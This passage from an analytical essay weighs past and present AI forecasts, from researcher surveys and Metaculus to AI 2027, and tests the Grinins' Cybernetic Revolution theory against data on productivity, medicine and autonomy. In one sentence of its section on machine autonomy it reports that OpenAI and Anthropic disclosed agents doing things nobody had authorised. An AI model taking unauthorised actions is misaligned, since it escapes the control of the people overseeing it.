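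The data did not support the idea that forecasters tend to choose dates near their own expected deaths. Of the 55 forecasts for which Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22 per cent) fell within five years of the expected death. An even spread over the sixty years around that date would have put about 17 per cent in that range.

This refutes the claim that predicted dates cluster at the end of the forecaster's life, but not the weaker claim that forecasters usually expect to live to see the event. A 45-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years will probably expect to live that long, even if fear of death had no effect on the date. Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, would be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045, so his hope of living to see the Singularity also depends on his medical forecasts.

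### Sceptics have missed too

Sceptics give dates less often, so fewer of their forecasts can be tested this way. The forecast that machines will never think, for example, could be proved wrong but not right, because it has no deadline.

Of the early critics, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus came closest to making a testable claim. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he argued that AI research repeatedly produced an early success, then excitement, then a stall. He was right that computers would struggle with ambiguous language, and his account of the field fits the next two decades better than Simon's. But he thought that computers might be near the limit of their abilities, and that researchers could make no direct progress towards intelligent machines with digital computers. Digital computers have since beaten the best human players at chess and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and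 they translate between most major languages.

To his credit, Brooks made his doubts easy to check by publishing dated predictions on 1 January 2018 about self-driving cars, AI and space travel up to 2050. *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019) was the first of his annual reviews of them. He predicted that before 2032 no driverless taxi service in a major American city would let passengers choose where to get in and out. Waymo has offered roughly that to the public in San Francisco since 2024, although its cars may stop a short walk from the chosen spot and can get advice from remote staff.

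The economist Bryan Caplan had the best score in Luu's review of forecasters, at 100 per cent. Luu attributes this to Caplan's very conservative predictions and his habit of betting against other people's bad ones. This strategy is a sensible way to win bets, but it depends on the world not changing very quickly. In January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his economics exam, Caplan bet that no AI would get A grades on most of his exams before 2029. Two months later, GPT-4 got an A on the same exam that ChatGPT had taken.

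### When progress outran the forecasts

Professional forecasters have made similar errors. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt paid a group of them to predict how well AI would do on MATH, a collection of competition problems. They expected a score of about 13 per cent in mid-2022 and 52 per cent in 2025. A Google model reached 50 per cent in June 2022.

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament that asked for the probability that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Specialists gave an average of 8.6 per cent, and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, gave 2.3 per cent. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. A good general record did not help much here, perhaps because superforecasters succeed partly by assuming that most things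 change slowly. The institute warned in a 2026 report that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

These cases all involve tests with clear answers, where AI has improved fastest. Forecasts about work, by contrast, have tended to overestimate progress. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists and train new ones. Hall's forecast about scientists also overestimated progress.

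*AI 2027*, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario that covers both tests and work. In it, AI systems surpass the best human programmers in March 2027 and become superintelligent by the end of that year. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, already thought 2028 somewhat more likely when it was published. In early 2026 the project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. Progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, but most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule.

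If everything continued at 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, AI would overtake the best programmers in about March 2028 and become superintelligent in about the middle of 2029. A delay of under two years would make little difference to most governments' plans. However, the project graded 2025, which was the easiest part of the scenario to predict because it mostly extended existing trends. The scenario's boldest claims concern 2027, when AI research is supposed to speed itself up, and results from 2025 can't test them.

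The project is a more credible judge of its own work than Kurzweil is of his, because it reported falling behind. It moved its estimates later in 2025, then returned to 2027 in November 2026. That same month, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year.

### How surveys and forecasting platforms moved

Forecasts in surveys of AI researchers have moved less smoothly than headlines suggest. Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts asked researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The table shows the year by which respondents, taken together, gave each milestone a 50 per cent chance.

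| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for tasks hardly changed, while the date for occupations moved 26 years later. In 2023, after ChatGPT had shown what language models could do, both dates were much earlier.

The gap between the columns is more worrying than the movement. In 2023 the two dates were 69 years apart, even though occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Respondents may have pictured different things, such as a laboratory demonstration for one question and a robot working as a plumber for the other. A plan that depends on a particular decade can't rely on a survey whose answer changes by about seven decades with the wording.

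Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers make and update predictions, have swung more widely. In 2020 its users thought the first general AI system was about fifty years away. By the end of 2024 they expected it in about 2031. In July 2026 the forecast was slightly later, October 2032, even though AI systems had improved a great deal since 2024. The forecast for a "weakly general" system was August 2028. That question requires one system to succeed at a Turing test, a reading test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game, so the forecast depends on whichever comes last.

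The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, under a demanding definition that requires AI to outperform at least 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both dates assume that such AI arrives before 2100, which the experts considered 80 per cent likely. Without that assumption, the experts' forecasts imply only about a 40 per cent chance that it arrives by 2050.

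The difference between 2032 and 2050 comes partly from the definitions and partly from who made the forecasts. Metaculus users choose which questions to answer, and those who care most about AI may give the earliest dates. Neither group has a track record on this question, because the event hasn't happened. The institute's experts have underestimated progress on tests, but Hinton's mistake suggests that test results may be a poor guide to when AI will master whole occupations.

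### Dates and direction

Chess is a rare case in which an early forecast about AI has a definite outcome. In 1958 Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world champion within ten years. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 29 years after their deadline. In the 1980s Kurzweil predicted that a computer would beat the champion by 1998. Chess programs already had official ratings that had risen steadily for years, so he could extend the trend to the champion's rating.

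Forecasters of human-level AI can measure the price of computation, the length of tasks that AI completes, or its scores in mathematics, but they have to guess which value of each measure corresponds to a human's general ability.

Errors in past AI forecasts have changed direction, so their average is a poor guide for correcting new ones. Someone who read in 2015 that AI forecasts were too optimistic by decades, and so added decades to predictions for mathematics, would have made those predictions much worse. But assuming that AI always beats expectations would have led to badly wrong predictions about radiologists. The failed dates are a good reason for wide ranges that include both the next few years and the second half of the century.

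The optimists have a better record on the direction of progress. Machines have since done many things that Dreyfus and later sceptics thought far off or impossible, which is a reason to doubt new claims that AI has reached its limit. This record gives much less support to forecasts of a singularity. A forecast that machines would do more of what people do would have been correct in every decade since 1950, including those in which AI research stalled, and would still have been correct if progress were about to level off.

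## Has technology followed the forecast of the Cybernetic Revolution so far?

The theory of the Cybernetic Revolution can't yet be judged as a whole, because it puts its largest changes in the 2030s and later. But in 2022 Grinin and colleagues also wrote that technical progress had slowed in the 1990s and would not pick up again until the mid-2030s or early 2040s. Most of the years since the 1990s had already passed by then, so only the part about the years after 2022 is a forecast. ChatGPT appeared just as that period began, at the end of 2022.

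### What the theory predicts, and when

The table lists the main statements by the theory's proponents that evidence could contradict. The second statement comes from *Self-Regulation as a Global Evolutionary Mega-Trend*, which has no date but cites works from 2016.

| Statement | Made in | Period | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical progress is slow | 2022 | 1990s to mid-2030s or early 2040s | Mixed, and wrong for AI |
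| Medicine has a breakthrough | about 2016 | between the 2020s and 2030s | Undecided |
| The final phase begins | 2022 | about 2030 | Not yet due |
| Medicine leads the final phase | 2022 | from about 2030 | Not yet due, but in trouble |
| Self-regulating systems spread through production and social life | 2022 | 2030s to 2070s | Not yet due, with some early support |
| AI does not replace 30 to 50 per cent of jobs | 2024 | by 2030 | On course |
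| Robots threaten drivers' jobs | 2024 | within 30 years | Beginning in a few cities |
| Human-level AI arrives | 2025 | 2027–2029 | Not yet due |

The forecast has changed between versions. The essay on self-regulation put the medical breakthrough between the 2020s and the 2030s. In the 2022 article, the final phase runs from 2030 to 2055, and Grinin and colleagues write only that it "may start" in medicine. Their dates also fit poorly with the burst of invention this phase is supposed to bring, because slow progress until the early 2040s would take up at least two-fifths of it.

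The standard for self-regulation has also risen, which makes the forecast harder to fulfil. The essay counted self-driving cars as an existing example of the most advanced kind of system. Harper reports that, according to the 2024 book, no system yet works fully on its own and car navigation is an early step towards one.

A smaller change makes the forecast easier to fulfil. The "I" in MANBRIC stood for information technology in 2022 but for "ICT and AI" by 2024, so a boom in AI now counts as a success for the group of seven technologies even if medicine plays little part in it.

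### Has progress slowed since the 1990s?

Grinin and colleagues write that progress accelerated in the revolution's first phase, from 1955 to 1995, and slowed in the second, but the rate they use to calculate the singularity moves in the opposite direction. It fell when the first phase began, and it rises in the second because they expect that phase to last 35 years, compared with 40 for the first.

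They also cite the history of science and technology that Huebner used, and say its counts of inventions show a slowdown in the 1970s and 1990s compared with the 1950s and 1960s. But the 1970s fall within the phase they describe as fast.

Productivity, or output per hour worked, provides a more independent test. In *The Productivity Gap between Europe and the United States* (2008), Bart van Ark, Mary O'Mahony and Marcel Timmer compared productivity growth before and after 1995. In fifteen European countries, it fell from 2.4 to 1.5 per cent a year, as the theory would predict. In the United States, which led the spread of computers and the internet, it rose from 1.2 to 2.3 per cent.

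Rich countries had a long spell of slow productivity growth, but in the United States, the leading economy, it began a decade later than the theory suggests. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output per hour in American business outside farming grew by 2.7 per cent a year between 2000 and 2007 but by only 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. Growth has since recovered to about 2 per cent. Technology was probably not the only cause of the slowdown, since the financial crisis of 2008 also cut investment.

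Medical indicators are mixed. Jack Scannell and colleagues found in *Diagnosing the Decline in Pharmaceutical R&D Efficiency* (2012) that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research had halved about every nine years since 1950. But American regulators approved roughly twice as many new drugs a year in the ten years to 2025 as in the 2000s. American cancer death rates fell by about 1 per cent a year in the 1990s and by about 2 per cent a year between 2015 and 2020.

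The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from about $95 million in 2001 to about $500 in 2022. Cheaper sequencing helps researchers, but Olshansky and colleagues found that gains in life expectancy slowed over much of the same period. Medicine's tools have improved much faster than its results, so a forecaster can find either a slowdown or an acceleration depending on the indicator.

AI progress has not slowed, and on tests it has sped up. Epoch AI's index combines the results of many tests on one scale. The best score rose by about 16 points in the 21 months after GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, and by about 25 points in the next 21 months, reaching 167 in September 2026. A point on this scale has no natural meaning, so the index doesn't measure how much more useful the systems have become.

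The length of tasks that AI models can complete, as measured by METR, has also grown faster in recent years. According to *Time Horizon 1.1*, it doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. In March 2026 METR corrected an error that had raised the results for recent models by up to 20 per cent, which makes the speed-up slightly smaller. METR's tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the latest models may have continued the trend or fallen below it.

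The claim of a general slowdown is partly right about the economy before 2022 but badly wrong about AI since then. Grinin and colleagues could reply that AI is only one technology and that average progress across all technologies is still slow. That may be true, but they don't say how to calculate the average.

### Is medicine in the lead?

In the theory, medicine drives progress in the other technologies, but so far computing has more often driven progress in medicine. For example, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, came from DeepMind, an AI company whose earlier successes were in board games. By mid-2025, American regulators had authorised more than 1,200 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them in radiology. Most help a doctor interpret an image, and the doctor still makes the decision.

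Casgevy and the treatment for KJ Muldoon are medical breakthroughs, but they don't fit the theory very well. Doctors carried out both treatments, and nothing they put into the patients monitors the body and adjusts itself. The theory predicts self-regulating systems, so a cure that needs no ongoing regulation supports it only indirectly.

Automated insulin pumps are much better evidence. In 2016 American regulators approved the first pump that measures a diabetic's blood sugar and adjusts the background supply of insulin every few minutes. It is a self-regulating system in the Grinins' sense, works on the human body, and reached patients six years before ChatGPT. The wearer still has to enter meals into the pump, because insulin acts too slowly to be given only after blood sugar has risen.

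But the pump does not support the theory's account of causes, because population ageing was not the main reason for building it. Regulators first approved it for people with type 1 diabetes aged 14 and over, many of whom are young.

Stronger evidence that ageing drives automation comes from factories. In *Demographics and Automation* (2022), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo show that countries that age faster adopt more industrial robots, because middle-aged manual workers become scarce. They estimate that ageing accounts for about a third of the differences between countries in robot adoption. This supports the Grinins' general idea that labour shortages encourage self-regulating technology. But it also suggests that investment in automation goes to factories as well as hospitals, which weakens the argument that medicine must come first.

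Timing is a further difficulty. New drugs usually spend six to ten years in human trials, while a software company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people on the day it is ready. A drug that enters trials in 2027 will probably not reach most patients before the mid-2030s, so any treatment that will lead a revolution from about 2030 should already be in trials. There are some candidates, including rentosertib, which researchers designed with the help of AI to treat a lung disease. In 2025 it gave encouraging results in a trial with 71 patients, which is too few to establish that a drug works.

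On present evidence, the prediction that medicine will be the leading sector is the weakest part of the theory. Medicine could still overtake computing in the 2030s, and a single drug that clearly slowed human ageing would greatly change the comparison.

### How well do machines run themselves?

METR's figure of 16 hours or more for Claude Mythos Preview is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes 50 per cent of the time. The system itself may take much more or much less time. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised needs a far higher success rate, and the tasks an agent can complete at that rate are shorter. METR's tasks come mostly from software and have results that a computer can check, so the figure is weak evidence about work such as running a hospital ward.

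People still often intervene in AI agents' work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that more than half of OpenAI's successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. People also choose the research goals. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in which agents had done things nobody had authorised, so a system that can work without help will not necessarily stay within its limits.

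Driverless taxis are the clearest example of an autonomous service that the public can use. In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. That is a large business by the standards of 2016, when the Grinins' essay already described self-driving cars as developed, but small compared with Uber, which arranged about 270 million rides and deliveries a week in the summer of 2025.

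A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how much a driverless taxi service can depend on a few people. Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from remote staff first. When lights failed across the city, many cars sent requests at once. Replies were slow, stationary cars blocked junctions, and Waymo suspended the service. Even if each car needs help only once a week, a thousand cars that need it in the same ten minutes require either a large staff or software that can handle more situations without help.

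Some factories need people even less often. The Japanese company Fanuc has used robots to build other robots since 2001, in halls that can run unattended for up to 30 days. Few manufacturers have automated as much. The International Federation of Robotics counted 162 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers worldwide in 2023. Even enthusiasts have sometimes scaled back automation. When Tesla struggled to produce its Model 3 in 2018, Elon Musk admitted that "excessive automation" had been a mistake.

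Fanuc can run its robots unattended partly because it controls everything that reaches them. Streets and patients are much less predictable. In 2025 a robot from Johns Hopkins University completed a long stage of gallbladder removal on eight sets of pig organs without a surgeon's help. The organs were outside the body, so they didn't bleed or move with breathing. Self-regulation is advancing, but it has gone furthest where engineers can simplify the surroundings or let a computer check the result.

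The evidence on social life is weaker. As early signs of systems that regulate behaviour, Grinin and colleagues mention car insurance that charges careful drivers less and a system of "total regulation of social behavior" in China. The insurance is a fair, if modest, example of feedback, but China's social credit system is a poor one because it is a patchwork of local schemes, business records and blacklists, with no single national score for each citizen. A person who ignores a court judgment may be unable to buy an air ticket, but a court makes that decision. The forecast concerns the period after 2030 and could still come true, though China has not gone as far towards it as they suggest.

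### How the theory's proponents responded to AI

The rise of language models put the Grinins in an awkward position. They had predicted the spread of machines that make decisions, but they had also predicted a pause before it and a leading role for medicine. In a two-part paper, Grinin, Grinin and Grinin (2024), in *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence*, concede that computing has moved up to "the level of artificial intelligence" and suggest that a new wave of interest in AI may have started in 2023. (The third author is Igor Grinin, a colleague at a technical university in Volgograd.)

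Grinin, Grinin and Grinin (2024) don't forecast an earlier final phase. In the second part of *The Evolution of Artificial Intelligence*, they doubt that there has been a "ChatGPT revolution". They write that it might be just another leap in information technology, after a dozen others, and they blame much of the excitement on companies that want to raise their share prices.

Several of the forecasters' cautious predictions look sensible. They rejected reports that AI would replace 30 to 50 per cent of jobs by 2030, and nothing close to that has happened. They also thought it optimistic to expect generative AI to add even 1 per cent to world output in ten years, whereas the bank Goldman Sachs forecast 7 per cent. Acemoglu has made a similar estimate to theirs for the United States. Since world output grows by about 3 per cent a year, an extra 1 per cent spread over a decade would be hard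 to detect.

Some of their other predictions already look too slow. They agreed that personal assistants based on language models would far outperform Siri and Alexa and be everywhere "in a decade or two". By October 2025, ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. They expected AI's effect on programmers to take decades, but within two years AI systems were writing most of the new code at Anthropic. They justified their caution partly by claiming that artificial neural networks have dozens of layers while the brain has hundreds of thousands or millions. Anatomists usually count six layers in most of the human cortex, and the number of layers is in any case a poor guide to what a network can do.

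They also misjudged demand. In the first part of the paper, they argued that fundamentally new kinds of computer would spread slowly in a "limited" market, because ordinary users are satisfied with what they have and only governments and very large companies want much more power. They were writing mainly about quantum computers and similar machines, and may be right about those. But a few very large companies now plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on computing, so a few customers can evidently pay for a lot of development. The paper did allow that a race in AI could speed things up.

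The paper's firmest claim is that AI will "always remain just a tool created and controlled by humans". It attributes the danger to unaccountable elites who control the tool. This is hard to reconcile with the 2024 book, which, according to Harper's summary, predicts that self-managing systems will form a level of organisation "beyond human control". The two positions are compatible if people keep setting the aims while machines make the decisions. The theory would then need to explain how people keep that power once they no longer understand or supervise the decisions.

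Korotayev has moved much further than the Grinins. In 2023 he and Leonid and Anton Grinin helped write a chapter on the world's future in *Modeling Social Self-Organization and Historical Dynamics* (Akaev, Malkov, Grinin and colleagues, 2023). It describes the present as a transition from an "epoch of growth" to an "era of deceleration", mainly because population growth is falling. Two years later, in the article that puts the probability of human-level AI by 2027–2029 close to one, Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev also forecast an era of singularity, lasting 15 to 20 years, in which humanity could take any of several paths. They think a close partnership between people and AI would lead to a good one.

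They are so confident because the predicted dates for human-level AI coincide with the dates when Korotayev's curves become infinite, 2027 and 2029. This is a weak argument. If one method gave 2028 and the other was equally likely to give any year in a forty-year range, the two would agree to within two years by chance about one time in ten. The coincidence is worth noticing, but it can't justify a probability close to one, especially when the curves barely constrain the date.

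The 2029 date is much earlier than the early-22nd-century date that Korotayev published with the Grinins. For 2028, the curve ending in 2106 gives a rate of about one major technological transition every 22 years, while the curve ending in 2029 gives about two turning points a year. The curves count different kinds of event, so they don't strictly contradict each other. But on the Grinins' timetable the late 2020s are the end of a lull, while on the 2025 timetable they are the most important years in human history.

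The timetables could be reconciled if human-level AI arrived by 2029 and set off the final phase in 2030. Grinin and colleagues would then have been right about the starting date but wrong about the cause, because an ageing population's need for medicine would have contributed little.

### Does AI belong to the preparation?

The best defence of the theory is that each revolution's middle phase prepares the inventions its final phase needs. Thomas Newcomen built a working steam engine in 1712, during the theory's middle phase of the Industrial Revolution. The engine pumped water out of mines for decades before James Watt's improvements helped steam transform industry. Language models might likewise be an impressive early invention whose main uses come later, perhaps in medical systems not yet designed. Harper adds that, according to the book, new technologies will start on a small scale, in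 restricted areas and at different times.

A second timeline in the book also supports the defence. It puts the start of a new Kondratieff wave in the 2020s. These waves are cycles of roughly half a century that some economists see in growth and technology. According to Harper, new technological patterns form early in each wave. An AI boom in the 2020s would therefore fit the wave timeline, even though it would be early under the production principle.

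This flexibility makes the defence plausible but also risky. If AI disappoints, supporters can call it preparation, and if it transforms the economy, they can call it the beginning of the final phase. Historians can describe Newcomen's engine as preparation only because they know what came afterwards. To avoid the same hindsight, the theory's supporters would have to say now what they would accept as evidence against them. Three results would be hard to explain away:

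1. Before 2030, machines run most of a large industry outside medicine, such as programming or taxi services, with little supervision. The main feature of the final phase would then have appeared early and in the wrong sector.
2. Productivity in the rich countries grows by 3 per cent a year or more for five years running before 2035. The forecast of a long slowdown would then be wrong for the economy as well as for AI.
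3. By 2045, hospitals get most of their self-managing systems by adapting products that companies first developed for other customers. Medicine would then have followed the revolution instead of leading it.

The thresholds are debatable, and a supporter might reasonably prefer 4 per cent or a different industry. But without some such threshold, no one will be able to judge in 2030 whether the final phase has begun.
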